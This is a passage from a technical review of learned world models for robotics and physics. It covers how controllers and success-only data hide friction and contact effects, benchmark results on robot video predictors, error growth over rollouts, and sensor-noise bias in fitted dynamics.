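Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend this analysis to models that must learn a latent state from observations. They assume that the true dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise, and that each observation contains the full state. If the state completely determines the action, the data identify only the combined effect of the dynamics and the controller, which for the block is 0.98 + 0.02 = 1. Adding random variation of size σ to the actions makes the separate effects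 identifiable. But they prove that a model whose excess error on the training distribution is δ can still have an error of δ/σ² on a broader range of actions, which is 100δ when σ = 0.1.

They also tested this in simulation, with four ways of turning the state into observations. They varied how much the actions depended on the state but kept the overall spread of actions the same. When the state fully determined the actions, the model predicted the effects of the usual actions accurately and those of alternative actions badly. As the actions depended less on the state, the errors on alternative actions shrank, and so did the errors of a planner that used the model to reach a goal. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the simulated dynamics were as simple as the theory assumes.

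### Seeing and doing

The do(a) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes between seeing what follows an action and doing the action. The interventional prediction error that Yu and colleagues proposed concerns doing. The controlled block's recordings show only what was seen to follow the controller's pushes. When the speed is 1 and the controller pushes with 0.02, the next speed is 1. They don't show what would happen if someone set the push to zero.

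Unlike in the example with the two bears, nothing is hidden from the model in the block's recordings. The controller sets each push from the speed alone, which the model also receives, so the model's predictions for the recorded pushes are correct even as predictions of what those pushes cause. But the recordings cover only the pushes the controller made, and, as Yang and colleagues note, a deterministic policy provides no evidence about the actions it never takes.

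*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* constructs a set of environments in which no amount of recorded data guarantees a good choice of action, but a single informative intervention reveals enough to choose the best action in every one. For the block, that intervention is to stop pushing for a second. The models in the table then predict speeds so far apart that a few noisy readings can distinguish the models. A more general theorem in *IADD-TR* (2026) shows that recordings in which the agent takes no action can identify the observable part of the next state, provided they cover the relevant states that the system can reach.

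### When the friction example holds

Chen and Zhu's example is possible only under particular conditions. On real recordings, dropping friction strictly lowers the prediction error only by chance, mostly in small datasets. A complexity penalty can remove friction even though this slightly raises the prediction error, if the penalty for keeping friction outweighs the reduction in error it provides. A controller can make the frictionless model fit just as well as the true one, if the controller's pushes are an almost fixed function of the speed and the effect of a push isn't already specified in the model. Outside these conditions, minimising prediction error on real data tends to recover friction.

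It is hard to say how often the conditions hold. A large robot dataset will usually contain some objects that slide freely after a gripper releases them, which is enough to reveal their friction. But it can contain far fewer examples of a particular surface, such as a wet floor. Robots also mostly record data while pursuing a goal, rather than moving at random. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) reports that a model could recover the state of the simulated system Reacher from random-walk data but not from data that a goal-directed policy had collected, because the policy kept returning to a small range of states. That result concerns the latent state, not friction, but it suggests that narrow data are a realistic problem.

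These conditions apply to training on real recordings. A self-evolution loop that trains a model on its own rollouts, or on a selected subset of them, can remove friction in other ways.

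## Spurious correlations in world models trained on robot and video data

Most robot recordings show successful attempts, because operators try to succeed when collecting training data and developers often filter out failures. A model trained on these recordings sees many examples of a gripper closing and an object rising, but few of a gripper closing on empty air. It can learn the spurious correlation that a closed gripper lifts the object, which fits most of the recordings but fails when the gripper closes in the wrong place.

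### How successful demonstrations hide friction

A gripper with two fingers holds an object by friction. If each finger presses with a force N, and μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and object, the grip can carry a weight W only if

2μN ≥ W

A 200-gram apple weighs about 2 newtons, so with μ = 0.5 each finger has to press with at least 2 newtons. If the demonstrators always press with 5 newtons, every grasp succeeds, and the recordings fit "the apple rises if the gripper closes on it" just as well as they fit the true rule. The recordings show only that μ is at least 0.2. A planner that relies on the simpler rule might choose a force of 1 newton to avoid bruising the apple, and drop it. The controller that hid the sliding block's friction caused the same problem, because its pushes varied too little to reveal friction's effect.

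Filtering out failures causes a different error. Suppose a grip of 2 newtons holds an apple about half the time, because apples vary. If developers delete the failed attempts, the remaining recordings show this grip working every time. A model trained on them learns what follows the action given that the attempt succeeded, which is different from P(s′ | h, do(a)). The model will be wrong even about an action that appears often in its data, and more data filtered in the same way won't help.

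If the training data include some failures, a model can lower its loss by learning the true rule. Suppose a model predicts the probability that an object will rise, and its loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If 1% of recorded grasps miss, a model that ignores where the gripper closed does best by always predicting 99%, and its average loss is 0.056. If 20% miss, its lowest possible average loss is 0.50, about nine times as much. A model that uses the position perfectly has a loss of zero in both cases. For a video model, the reduction in loss may be far smaller, since the loss covers the whole image and the object may fill only a small part of it.

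### Predictions compared with real robots

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurements in *WorldOracle*. They recorded robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. A world model receives only the first image and the recorded actions, and generates a video of what follows. The researchers could then compare this video with the recording, which shows what the actions really caused. They tested five models on two robots, the AgiBot G2 and the YAM, and three on human hands, with NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 in both groups.

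The benchmark has three "stress tests". Causal obedience tests whether the prediction follows the given actions, including bad ones. Distribution transport tests whether it stays accurate with different robots, and with actions from an autonomous policy, which hesitates and corrects itself differently from a human operator. Temporal endurance tests whether it stays accurate over long rollouts. The human-operated test episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts each.

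About 40% of the attempts in those episodes fail. The AgiBot training recordings also include failed attempts, about 20% of the total, so that models can learn what bad actions lead to. Even so, in one example the real gripper misses a piece of fruit and the model shows it picking the fruit up. The benchmark's scores don't separate false successes from other wrong outcomes, so they can't show how common this error is.

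For outcomes, a language model (GPT-5.5) checks statements such as "the banana is on the table" against the predicted image at the end of each attempt. A second score measures how close the arm and the objects are to their real positions throughout. Both run from 0 to 100. These are the results for human-operated episodes on the AgiBot G2:

| Model | Outcomes, first 30 s | Outcomes, full episode | Positions, first 30 s | Positions, full episode |
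|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

A model that turned every failure into a success would get about 40% of attempts wrong, and would still get partial credit on those for objects the robot hadn't touched. Four of the five models score below 60 even in the first 30 seconds, so they probably make other mistakes too. The true figures may be somewhat worse, because GPT-5.5 is an imperfect judge. When Duan and colleagues replaced 40 correct final images with earlier ones that contradicted the statement under test, its score fell by 68% on average, whereas a perfect judge's would have fallen by 100%. The ranking of predictions is more reliable, since people comparing pairs of videos agreed with the benchmark's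 scores 88–93% of the time.

All the models placed the robot's arm more accurately than the objects it was handling. In the first 30 seconds of the AgiBot episodes, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the objects, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. One would expect this from a model that has learned how an arm looks when it follows a command but represents contact, weight and friction poorly.

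Some of the gap comes from the scoring, however. The position score falls when few patches of the image match, and a small object covers few patches. In one of the benchmark's own checks, the main camera gets a position score of only 69.9 but 100 on every other score, as an exact copy of the real video would. The arm's part of the position score must be 100, which leaves about 40 for the objects, so even a perfect prediction can get a low object score. The maximum object score must be higher than 40 on average, because GE-Sim 2.0 could not have reached 81.4 overall with an object score below about 63. Cosmos 3's 45.4 therefore does reflect real errors, but the difference between 89.4 and 45.4 exaggerates them.

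A world model can predict positions accurately and still get the outcome wrong. In one prediction, the arm follows its real path fairly closely (a position score of 80.8), but the drawer that the real robot closed stays open. When an autonomous policy chose the actions, GE-Sim 2.0 scored higher than IRASim for positions (78.7 against 51.6) but slightly lower for outcomes (57.0 against 62.2), though the difference in outcomes is within the margin of error.

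GE-Sim 2.0's lead on positions may come from how it receives actions. It gets a map of the commanded gripper positions drawn onto each camera image, so it doesn't have to learn where coordinates would appear in the picture. Duan and colleagues suggest this explanation but say their comparison can't establish it, because the models also differ in architecture, memory and previous training. GE-Sim 2.0's earlier training used the AgiBot G1, a close relative of the G2. On the YAM, which looks quite different, its lead over the next-best model on the combined score shrank from about 20 points to about 7.

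The decline over full episodes is also hard to attribute to one cause. If a model wrongly shows a fruit landing in a basket, the next attempt starts with the fruit in the wrong place, so even a correct rule for grasping would produce a wrong picture. The outcome score of JointControlVideo, one of the human-hand models, stayed at about 56 over the full episodes, while its position score fell from 57.2 to 23.8.

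### Actions that should fail

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, tested for false successes more directly. They took recorded actions that succeed at a task and changed them in one of six ways: too little grip force, releasing too early, letting the object slip while carrying it, unsteady contact, a tilted wrist, or overshooting the approach. They define a model's "optimism bias" as the probability that it predicts success when the action should fail:

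OB = P(predicted success | the action really fails)

Their "failure preservation" score is 1 − OB, as a percentage.

Their proposed explanation is that a model combines two factors:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

The prior reflects what usually happens in scenes like this one, and the residual adjusts for the particular action. Suppose the prior favours success by 99 to 1, because nearly all the training videos end well, and the residual for the altered action favours failure by 20 to 1. Multiplying the two still gives odds of 99 to 20 in favour of success, so the model predicts success 83% of the time. Yang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and don't measure the two factors separately.

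Their best evidence comes from comparing models before and after further training on recordings of a humanoid robot succeeding at tasks. With normal actions, the 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo went from completing 14% of tasks to 92%, but its failure preservation fell from 48.7 to 23.1. The 14-billion-parameter version went from 18% to 92%, while its failure preservation stayed at 12.8. Greater size didn't help, since the larger version had lower failure preservation than the smaller one both before and after this training.

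These numbers are unreliable as rates of false success. Before the extra training, the larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of tasks when given the right actions, yet it counted as predicting success for 87% of the wrong actions. This is probably because the evaluation compares the altered prediction with the normal one, so a model that ignores the change can count as optimistic even when neither video shows the task being completed. The score may come closer to measuring whether the model responds to the action at all.

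A model can also score well on failure preservation by being bad at the task. Wan 2.1, a general video generator, had the highest score, 87.2, but completed only 58% of normal tasks. Kling 3.0 Omni completed all of them and scored 35.9. Competence doesn't always lower the score that much, since Happy Horse completed 96% and scored 56.4.

The samples are also small. Nearly all the failure-preservation scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model. If so, the smaller DreamDojo went from 19 correct cases to 9. That drop is probably not due to chance, though the size of the effect is uncertain. WorldOracle's failures also happened on real hardware, while MiraBench relies on the altered actions being bad enough to fail, and a slightly weaker grip might still hold.

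Neither benchmark isolates the effect of training only on successes. To do that, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on equal amounts of data from the same tasks, with failures in only one of the sets. The argument about grip force shows why success-only data can't teach the true rule by itself, and the benchmarks show that current models often get contact wrong. The lack of failures in the data plausibly causes many of these errors, but some may come from blurry images, limited memory or weak use of the action.

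### Generalising by resemblance

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's video generator Sora started a debate about whether such models are world models. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, using scenes simple enough to score exactly. They trained video generators from scratch on simulated balls that rolled at constant speed, collided, or fell in an arc. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. The researchers then measured the balls' speeds in the generated video.

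Trained on 3 million videos of a ball moving at constant speed, their 310-million-parameter model had an average speed error of 0.012 on new videos from the same range of sizes and speeds. The measuring method alone produces an error of 0.010, so this is almost perfect. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce this error. A smaller model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

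These balls keep the same speed, as the sliding block would without friction. A model that had learned this rule would apply it at any speed. Kang and colleagues think their models instead copy the closest training example. Suppose the sliding block's training speeds go up to 1.5, and a model has to predict the next speed of an unpushed block moving at 3. The correct answer is 2.94, but a model that copies its closest example predicts about 1.47. Within the training range, copying and applying the rule can be almost impossible to tell apart.

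Further experiments support this explanation. One model trained only on balls with speeds of 1.0–1.25 and 3.75–4.0. When given a ball with a speed between these ranges, it tended to speed the ball up or slow it down towards one of them. Another model trained on fast balls moving in both directions. It sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction, presumably because a fast ball going the other way was the closest match. The models also consistently prioritised some features over others when features conflicted. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares in all 1,400 test cases.

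These failures depend on where the test cases fall relative to the training data. When the researchers narrowed the gap in the training speeds, the model got most of the intermediate speeds right. In the collision videos, they left out blocks of speed combinations, and errors stayed small where training examples surrounded the missing block. Errors were large for combinations beyond the edges of the training data.

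More variety helped in complicated scenes as well. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which fell, collided and rubbed against each other. People then judged whether the generated videos looked physically wrong. The share of abnormal videos for object combinations absent from training fell from 67% to 10% as the number of training combinations rose from 6 to 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, but variety probably caused most of the improvement, because the error rate on familiar combinations was already only 3% with the smaller training set.

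The models in this study are tiny by current standards and predict from opening frames without taking any actions as input, so their failures don't establish that a current robot model would make the same mistakes. But the study shows that a model can predict almost perfectly within its training range without having learned a general law, and that testing it on randomly held-out videos from the same range would never reveal this.

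### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on planetary orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions well, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation in new systems, but it predicted forces badly. The first force test used our own solar system and gave the model the true force at 1% of the points as examples. Our solar system falls within the range of the training data, so unfamiliar orbits can't explain the poor force predictions.

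The nonsensical laws of gravitation came from a larger set of solar systems and from symbolic regression, which searches for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Some of the formulas the search found for five samples, such as cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), don't include distance. When the same search used predictions from a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

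One objection is that the recorded orbits don't contain enough information. A planet's mass, m₂, hardly affects its own path round a much heavier sun, so the model can't infer m₂ from the path, although the force depends on it. To address this, Vafa and colleagues gave the model the true force at two points of each test orbit, which is enough to determine the effect of the masses. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. The results were about as poor, and the formula this time was m₁/eʳ.

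A better objection is that predicting these orbits did not require Newton's law. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on each other and produced every path from Kepler's equation, so an ellipse fits each one exactly. The model's poor force predictions are therefore good evidence that it had no readily usable form of Newton's law, but not that it lacked anything it needed to predict ordinary orbits.

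The same researchers found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained models to predict the next move and then trained them further to output the board. The boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right ones. The models seemed to keep the information they needed for the next move and lose the rest. A world model trained to predict the next step might lose information about friction in the same way, because friction barely affects that step.

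In their reply, Liu and colleagues argue that the setup lacked the simple assumptions that space is smooth, that motion is continuous, and that the next position depends mainly on recent ones. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as separate symbols, like words, so it had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. With these assumptions, their transformer could learn Newton's force, so the original failure isn't a general limit on transformers.

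### Testing friction itself

A failed prediction can mean that the model hasn't learned the physical law, that the test case falls outside its training data, or that its input doesn't contain enough information to determine the outcome. Kang and colleagues give an example of the third case, in which a ball reaches a gap that is wider or narrower than the ball by about a pixel. Even a model with perfect physics couldn't predict from the image whether the ball would fit.

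Some of their scenes had friction, but they didn't vary it. A test could do so with the sliding block. Suppose a model trains on videos of tables where the block loses between 1% and 3% of its speed per step, with a small band around 2% left out. The opening clip has to be long enough to reveal the friction. Three frames would give only two speeds, such as 1 and 0.98 on one table and 1 and 0.99 on another. The difference between the tables would then be as small as the measurement error in the ball experiments.

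If the model failed at 2%, with familiar values on both sides, that would be strong evidence that it hadn't learned how friction works. At 5%, the block keeps 8% of its speed after a second, but a model that copied its closest example would predict 22%. That error would show that the model hadn't learned a general law, but it would be weaker evidence of a practical problem, because it wouldn't matter to a robot that never encounters such a table.

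Success at 2% could also be misleading. Blocks on the training tables keep an average of about 38% of their speed after a second, and a block at 2% keeps 36%, so a model that ignored friction and always predicted the average would look almost right. The test would therefore need to include several friction values and check that the predicted speed changes with them.

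## How errors in the estimated state grow during a rollout

Some errors in the estimated state shrink during a rollout. In the earlier example, where the encoder puts the sliding block's speed at 1.1 instead of 1, a transition function with the right friction shrinks the error from 0.1 to 0.036 over a second, because friction slows the predicted block and the real one by the same proportion. Other errors grow, and Chen and Zhu write that "minor inaccuracies in latent state estimation can accumulate into catastrophic failures". With a broom balanced on its end, a small error in the estimated angle grows at every step, and the model may predict that the broom falls to the wrong side.

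The model's parameters stay fixed throughout a rollout, so these errors disappear when the next rollout starts from new observations. Drift is a different process, in which retraining changes the parameters. But when a self-evolution loop trains on rollouts, the growth of errors within them determines how bad the training data are.

### A limit on the error

Suppose ẑ is the predicted latent state and z is the true one. Let f be the true transition function and f̂ the learned one, both with the same action. The error after the next step is

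f̂(ẑ) − f(z) = [f̂(ẑ) − f̂(z)] + [f̂(z) − f(z)]

The first bracket is what the learned function does to the error that was already there. The second is the new error that the function makes even from the correct state. Suppose the learned function never multiplies the distance between two states by more than L, its sensitivity (mathematicians call this the Lipschitz constant), and its one-step error is never more than ε. If e(h) is the size of the error after h steps, then

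e(h+1) ≤ L·e(h) + ε

Starting from a perfect estimate, the error is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two, and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. Adding up the series for H steps gives

e(H) ≤ ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply Hε when L = 1. *SJEPA* (2026) includes the encoder's error in the starting state too, which adds L^H·e(0). With ε = 0.01, the limits are:

| Sensitivity L | One-step errors, after 50 steps | One-step errors, after 500 steps | A starting error of 0.1, after 50 steps |
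|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.10 |
| 1.05 | 2.1 | about 8 billion | 1.1 |

When L is below 1, the error levels off at ε/(1 − L), which is 0.5 for L = 0.98. For the block, L is 1 − k, so friction damps the errors. A model that has lost its friction predicts that the block moves too fast, and it also carries every error in the estimated speed forward at full size.

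Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this bound that also covers random transitions. In their version, L is the smaller of the model's sensitivity and the real system's. For the frictionless model, L is therefore the real block's 0.98 instead of the model's 1. The model predicts that an unpushed block stays at a speed of 1, which is wrong by 0.02 at each step, so the bound on the error after 50 steps is 0.64. The actual error is also 0.64, since the real block has slowed to 0.36. Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is exact for deterministic linear systems.

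Using the real system's sensitivity requires the model's one-step error to be small on the states the model itself predicts, but the training data contain only real states.

### Equal one-step errors, different rollouts

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) illustrates how much this matters with a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model predicts the next image from the current one alone. When a bullseye is in the middle of its target, the current image doesn't show which way it is moving, so the model sometimes puts it in the wrong place. The model can predict everything else perfectly.

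When the model misplaces a bullseye, the resulting image is unlike anything in the training data, so the model makes more mistakes on it, and after a few steps whole targets disappear. Another model misplaces bullseyes in the same way on real images, but its targets survive because it still makes sensible predictions from the flawed images. The two models have the same one-step error on real data, yet only the second is useful for planning. Alrasheed and colleagues note that such errors can also go unnoticed, because each prediction may look ordinary until the real outcome is observed.

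Talvitie's remedy is to run the model alongside the real environment and train it to predict the real next state from its own flawed prediction of the current state. Talvitie proves that the error this training minimises is a better guide to planning performance than ordinary one-step error when the environment is deterministic and the policy chooses actions without looking at the state. The training can go wrong when the environment involves chance. If a real coin lands heads and a perfect model's coin lands tails, the training penalises the model for predicting that its coin will stay tails.

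### When the bound is loose

The bound assumes that every error is as large as possible and pushes in the same direction. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) points out that it therefore ignores cancellation between errors. If the one-step errors were independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, the typical error after 50 steps at L = 1 would be about 0.07, far below the bound of 0.5.

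Errors from a wrong law of physics don't cancel as much. While a block slides in one direction, a model with too little friction overestimates its speed at every step. After one second, the model with k = 0.01 has an error of 0.24, while the bound calculated from its own sensitivity of 0.99 is 0.39. Most causal hallucinations are probably closer to this case than to random noise, so the bound is more relevant to them than its reputation suggests.

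Bounds on what a policy will earn can be much looser. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, bound the difference between the total reward a policy gets in the model and in reality. If the policy stays the same as the one that collected the data, their bound is

2γ·r·ε/(1 − γ)²

Here r is the largest possible reward per step, γ discounts later rewards, and ε is roughly how often the model's predicted next state would differ from the real one. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 198. If rewards are never negative, no policy can earn more than 100 in total discounted reward, so the bound guarantees nothing.

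This ε adds to the problem because it takes its maximum value whenever two distributions don't overlap, however close they are. A deterministic model of the block with k = 0.0199 would have the largest possible error, because its predicted speed is never exactly right. Asadi and colleagues avoid this by using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

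Janner and colleagues call their analysis overly pessimistic. According to their bound for short rollouts that start from real states, the best rollout length is zero, which means not using the model at all. They then measured how fast a model's error grew as the policy changed, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more training data. Under a bound that takes this into account, short rollouts can be better than none. Their algorithm, which uses many short rollouts, learned faster than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best methods that use no model. In the table's worst case, where L = 1.05, the limit is 2.1 after 50 steps but only 0.055 after five, which shows why short rollouts help.

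### How much errors grow in trained models

Bhand and Joshi (2026) measured this growth directly in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*. They took pairs of latent states from small trained models, rolled both states forward for 20 steps with the same actions, and compared the distance between them before and after. For 95% of the pairs, the distance grew by a factor of at most about 2.5 in a pendulum model and 3 in a model of a pole balanced on a cart. That is roughly 5% per step, so L = 1.05 is realistic, although this measurement is not a worst case.

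Bhand and Joshi also tried penalising differences between multi-step predictions and the encoded real observations. In a model of videos of moving handwritten digits, the growth factor fell from 4.96 to 1.01 and the prediction error halved. The pendulum model's factor fell only to 1.74, and the pole model's factor hardly changed. A lower factor isn't always better, though. A pole slightly off balance tips further, so a model in which small differences in tilt shrank would be physically wrong. The pendulum model's error after 20 steps was already tiny with a growth factor of 2.5, because its one-step errors were small.

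Prediction is harder from images than from a simulator's true states. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) compares models trained on each. In all three model families, predictions from images departed from the real trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. For the pole on a cart, velocity errors were largest during fast motion.

A rollout can also be wrong while each predicted state looks normal. If a model's pendulum swings 2% too slowly, it will be half a cycle behind after 25 swings, moving left when the real one moves right. *LeHami* (2026) reports a similar error in LeWM, the decoder-free world model. On a frictionless pendulum, 98% of LeWM's squared error in velocity after 30 steps came from failing to follow the real motion, although the predicted velocities were about as spread out as the real ones. This kind of error can't grow beyond the width of the swing,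 whereas the bound keeps rising whenever L is at least 1.

A model can avoid repeated steps by predicting the state 50 steps ahead directly. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that this can help when L is above 1, which it describes as normal for chaotic systems and for robots handling objects. But the model then has to learn a harder prediction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the main remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem. All five robot models declined over WorldOracle's full episodes, which is consistent with that conclusion.

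### Sensor noise that looks like friction

So far the learned law has been given, and the errors have come from using it. Errors in the estimated state can also make the law itself wrong during training. The earlier calculation of the block's prediction loss assumed that the model knew the current speed exactly and that only the next reading was noisy. Suppose instead that the current speed is also a sensor reading, with the same noise of 0.1, and that the pushes are known and don't depend on the speed. Fitting the next reading to the current one by least squares then gives

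fitted coefficient = 0.98 × (variance of speed)/(variance of speed + variance of noise) = 0.98 × 1/1.01 ≈ 0.970

The apparent friction is about 0.030, 50% higher than the true 0.02. An unusually high reading is probably high partly because of noise, so the next reading will tend to be lower even without friction. This drop adds to the friction estimate.

This is the opposite of Chen and Zhu's example. On real recordings, the exaggerated friction gives a slightly lower prediction error than the true value (0.01951 against 0.01960), and adding more recordings would not change that. Whether a model ends up with too much or too little friction depends on the source of the error. On the ice, where the true friction is 0.0002, the same noise would make it appear to be 0.010, about 50 times the true value.

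0.970 is the right factor for predicting one step ahead from one noisy reading. In a rollout, the correction for noise should happen only once, at the start, but the model applies it at every step. After one second, it predicts that the block has kept 22% of its speed, when the real block has kept 36%. The rollout will still look stable, because too much friction damps errors even faster.

In *Characterizing and correcting for the effect of sensor noise* (2015), Dawson, Hemati and colleagues derived this bias for a method that fits linear rules to measurements of fluid flow. They tested the method on a simulated oscillation that neither grew nor decayed. With noisy data, the fitted rule made the oscillation die away, and beyond a certain point more data didn't reduce the error. One of their corrections fits the rule forwards and backwards in time and combines the two fits, because their biases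 have opposite effects. For recordings of an unpushed block, the forward fit gives 0.970 and the backward fit implies 0.990. The square root of their product is 0.980.

Another correction uses an earlier reading. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Algorithms for Linear System Identification under Noisy Observations*, prove that it removes the bias for stable linear systems under mild conditions. For the block, the estimate is

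(average of y(t+1)·y(t−1)) / (average of y(t)·y(t−1))

where y is the sensor reading. The noise in y(t−1) has nothing to do with the noise in the other two readings, so it averages out of both lines of the fraction and leaves 0.98. This assumes random pushes that are independent from one step to the next.

A world model with a good encoder may avoid the problem, but one-step training doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the encoder multiplies a reading by c to allow for noise, and the transition function then multiplies the result by a. One-step training only determines the product, a·c ≈ 0.970. The correct solution has a = 0.98 and c = 0.99, but a = 0.970 and c = 1 gives the same one-step predictions. Scoring two-step predictions distinguishes the two solutions, because two-step predictions depend on a²·c.

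*The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) shows the same failure in simulated systems. For a system that should settle into a steady repeating cycle, a model trained on noisy readings as if they were true states predicted that the motion would die out, although adding random noise to the rollouts hid this. On a simpler noisy spiral, a method that first filtered the noise out of the state recovered the right amount of damping. A self-evolution loop that kept refitting its law to noisy estimates could add the same bias in every round.

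### When training recovers the true state

A world model usually learns its latent state during training, so the state is not guaranteed to correspond to real quantities. A quantity is identifiable if every solution that perfectly fits the data recovers it, apart from a harmless ambiguity such as its sign.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* proves a result of this kind for LeJEPA, the training method behind LeWM. The method has two aims. The encoder should give similar outputs for consecutive observations, and its outputs should follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which stops them all from becoming the same. The theorem assumes a world in which each true variable is Gaussian and evolves independently as

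z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise. An unknown function turns these variables into observations. If the encoder achieves the lowest possible loss, its output must be a rotation or reflection of the true variables.

The block's speed fits this description if ρ = 0.98 and somebody gives the block random pushes with a standard deviation of 0.2. The proof splits the encoder's output into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts. From one step to the next, the linear part has a correlation of 0.98, the quadratic part 0.98², and the cubic part 0.98³. Any distortion of the speed therefore makes the output less predictable, so the best encoder returns the speed itself, possibly with the sign reversed. The transition function that fits this output has the correct friction.

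Training never reaches the exact minimum, but the result weakens gradually as the loss rises above it. For the block, the lowest possible loss is 0.04. If training brings the loss within 0.001 of that, and the output has the right mean and variance, the average squared error in the recovered speed is at most 2.6% of the speed's variance. In simulations that met the assumptions, recovery was almost perfect with up to 2,048 variables.

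Real mechanical systems easily break these assumptions. The theorem assumes no sensor noise. It also requires each variable to evolve independently. A block's next position depends on its speed, so the theorem covers the speed alone but not the position and speed together. The paper proves that, within the class of worlds it considers, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian variables. In the Reacher comparison above, the encoder's output explained 95% of the variation in the joint angles with the random data, but the paper's overall measure of recovery never exceeded 50% with the goal-directed policy's data. The theorem also does not cover the effects of actions, which the model still has to learn.

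*world2vec* (2026) reports that random disturbances to the system help recovery. In one version of its model, the share of variation recovered rose from about 0.7 to 0.97 as the disturbances increased. Noise that moves the block can make friction easier to learn, as random pushes did when a controller was hiding the friction, although sensor noise makes it harder.

Rotating the latent state doesn't affect how errors grow, because it leaves all distances unchanged, but it does make the state harder to interpret. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that has to slide a cup without moving a knife. If one latent number mixes the two positions, changing it moves both objects. They prove that a model can separate such variables if no two of them affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and a technical condition rules out coincidental cancellations.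 Their method picks the rotation in which the observations depend on as few latent numbers as possible. An engineer who wanted to add a friction equation to a trained model would need a method like this to find which latent number represents speed.

### A pendulum whose energy drifts

*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) tested whether a world model follows a physical law that it was not explicitly given. Bao trained the world model of DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, on 204 short videos of a simulated pendulum with no friction and no motor. The pendulum's energy stays constant, apart from small fluctuations that the simulator introduces.

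After training, Bao froze the model and searched its latent state for a conserved quantity, using 52 further videos. The search considered polynomials of up to degree four in 12 latent directions, with 1,819 terms in all. It looked for the lowest value of

(average variance within a video)/(total variance across all videos)

This ratio is near zero for a quantity that stays constant during each video but differs between videos, as energy does. A second test then favoured quantities that relate to the model's own one-step changes as energy relates to motion in mechanics. The search never used the true angle, speed or energy.

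In three separately trained models, the quantity the search found had a correlation of 0.967 to 0.975 with the true energy. This alone is not conclusive, because the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91 in six untrained models with random parameters. Energy is essentially the only quantity that stays constant within each of these videos but differs between them, so the search can often construct it from any latent state that retains the angle and speed. Training mainly made the correlation more consistent across models.

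The other control was a damped pendulum, which lost 17% of its energy in each period. All its motions end at the same resting point, so no useful quantity stays constant. As expected, the search found none. The correlation with energy was below 0.1 in all three damped models, and the best candidate varied about 2,400 times as much within each video as in the frictionless models.

In the frictionless models, the energy-like quantity stayed nearly constant while the model received a new frame at every step, but it drifted when the frames stopped and the model ran on its own predictions. The stability with frames is weaker evidence about the transition function than it seems, because the real frames contain the right energy and could keep correcting the latent state.

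Bao then nudged the latent state back towards its starting energy at every step of the rollout:

z ← z − α·(C(z) − C₀)·∇C(z)/‖∇C(z)‖²

C is the energy-like quantity, C₀ is its initial value, and α sets the strength of the correction. The gradient ∇C points in the direction where C increases fastest. The strongest correction tested, α = 0.4, reduced the error in the predicted images over 50 steps by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three models.

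To test whether any similar constraint would have the same effect, Bao constrained each of the three models with 20 random polynomials. The random constraints raised the error by a median of 54%, and only 7 of the 60 trials lowered it. All seven were in the same model, where the best random constraint cut the error by 21.9%, compared with 2.9% for the energy-like quantity. Bao doesn't know why. In the other two models, no random constraint did better than the energy-like quantity.

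*LeHami*'s result suggests a possible reason for the small improvement. Restoring the energy stops the predicted swing from becoming too wide or too narrow, but it doesn't correct the pendulum's position within the swing. Most of the remaining error could be in the timing, although the two studies used different models. Bao also found that the accumulated error in the energy-like quantity explained at most 19% of the variation in how badly rollouts deteriorated.

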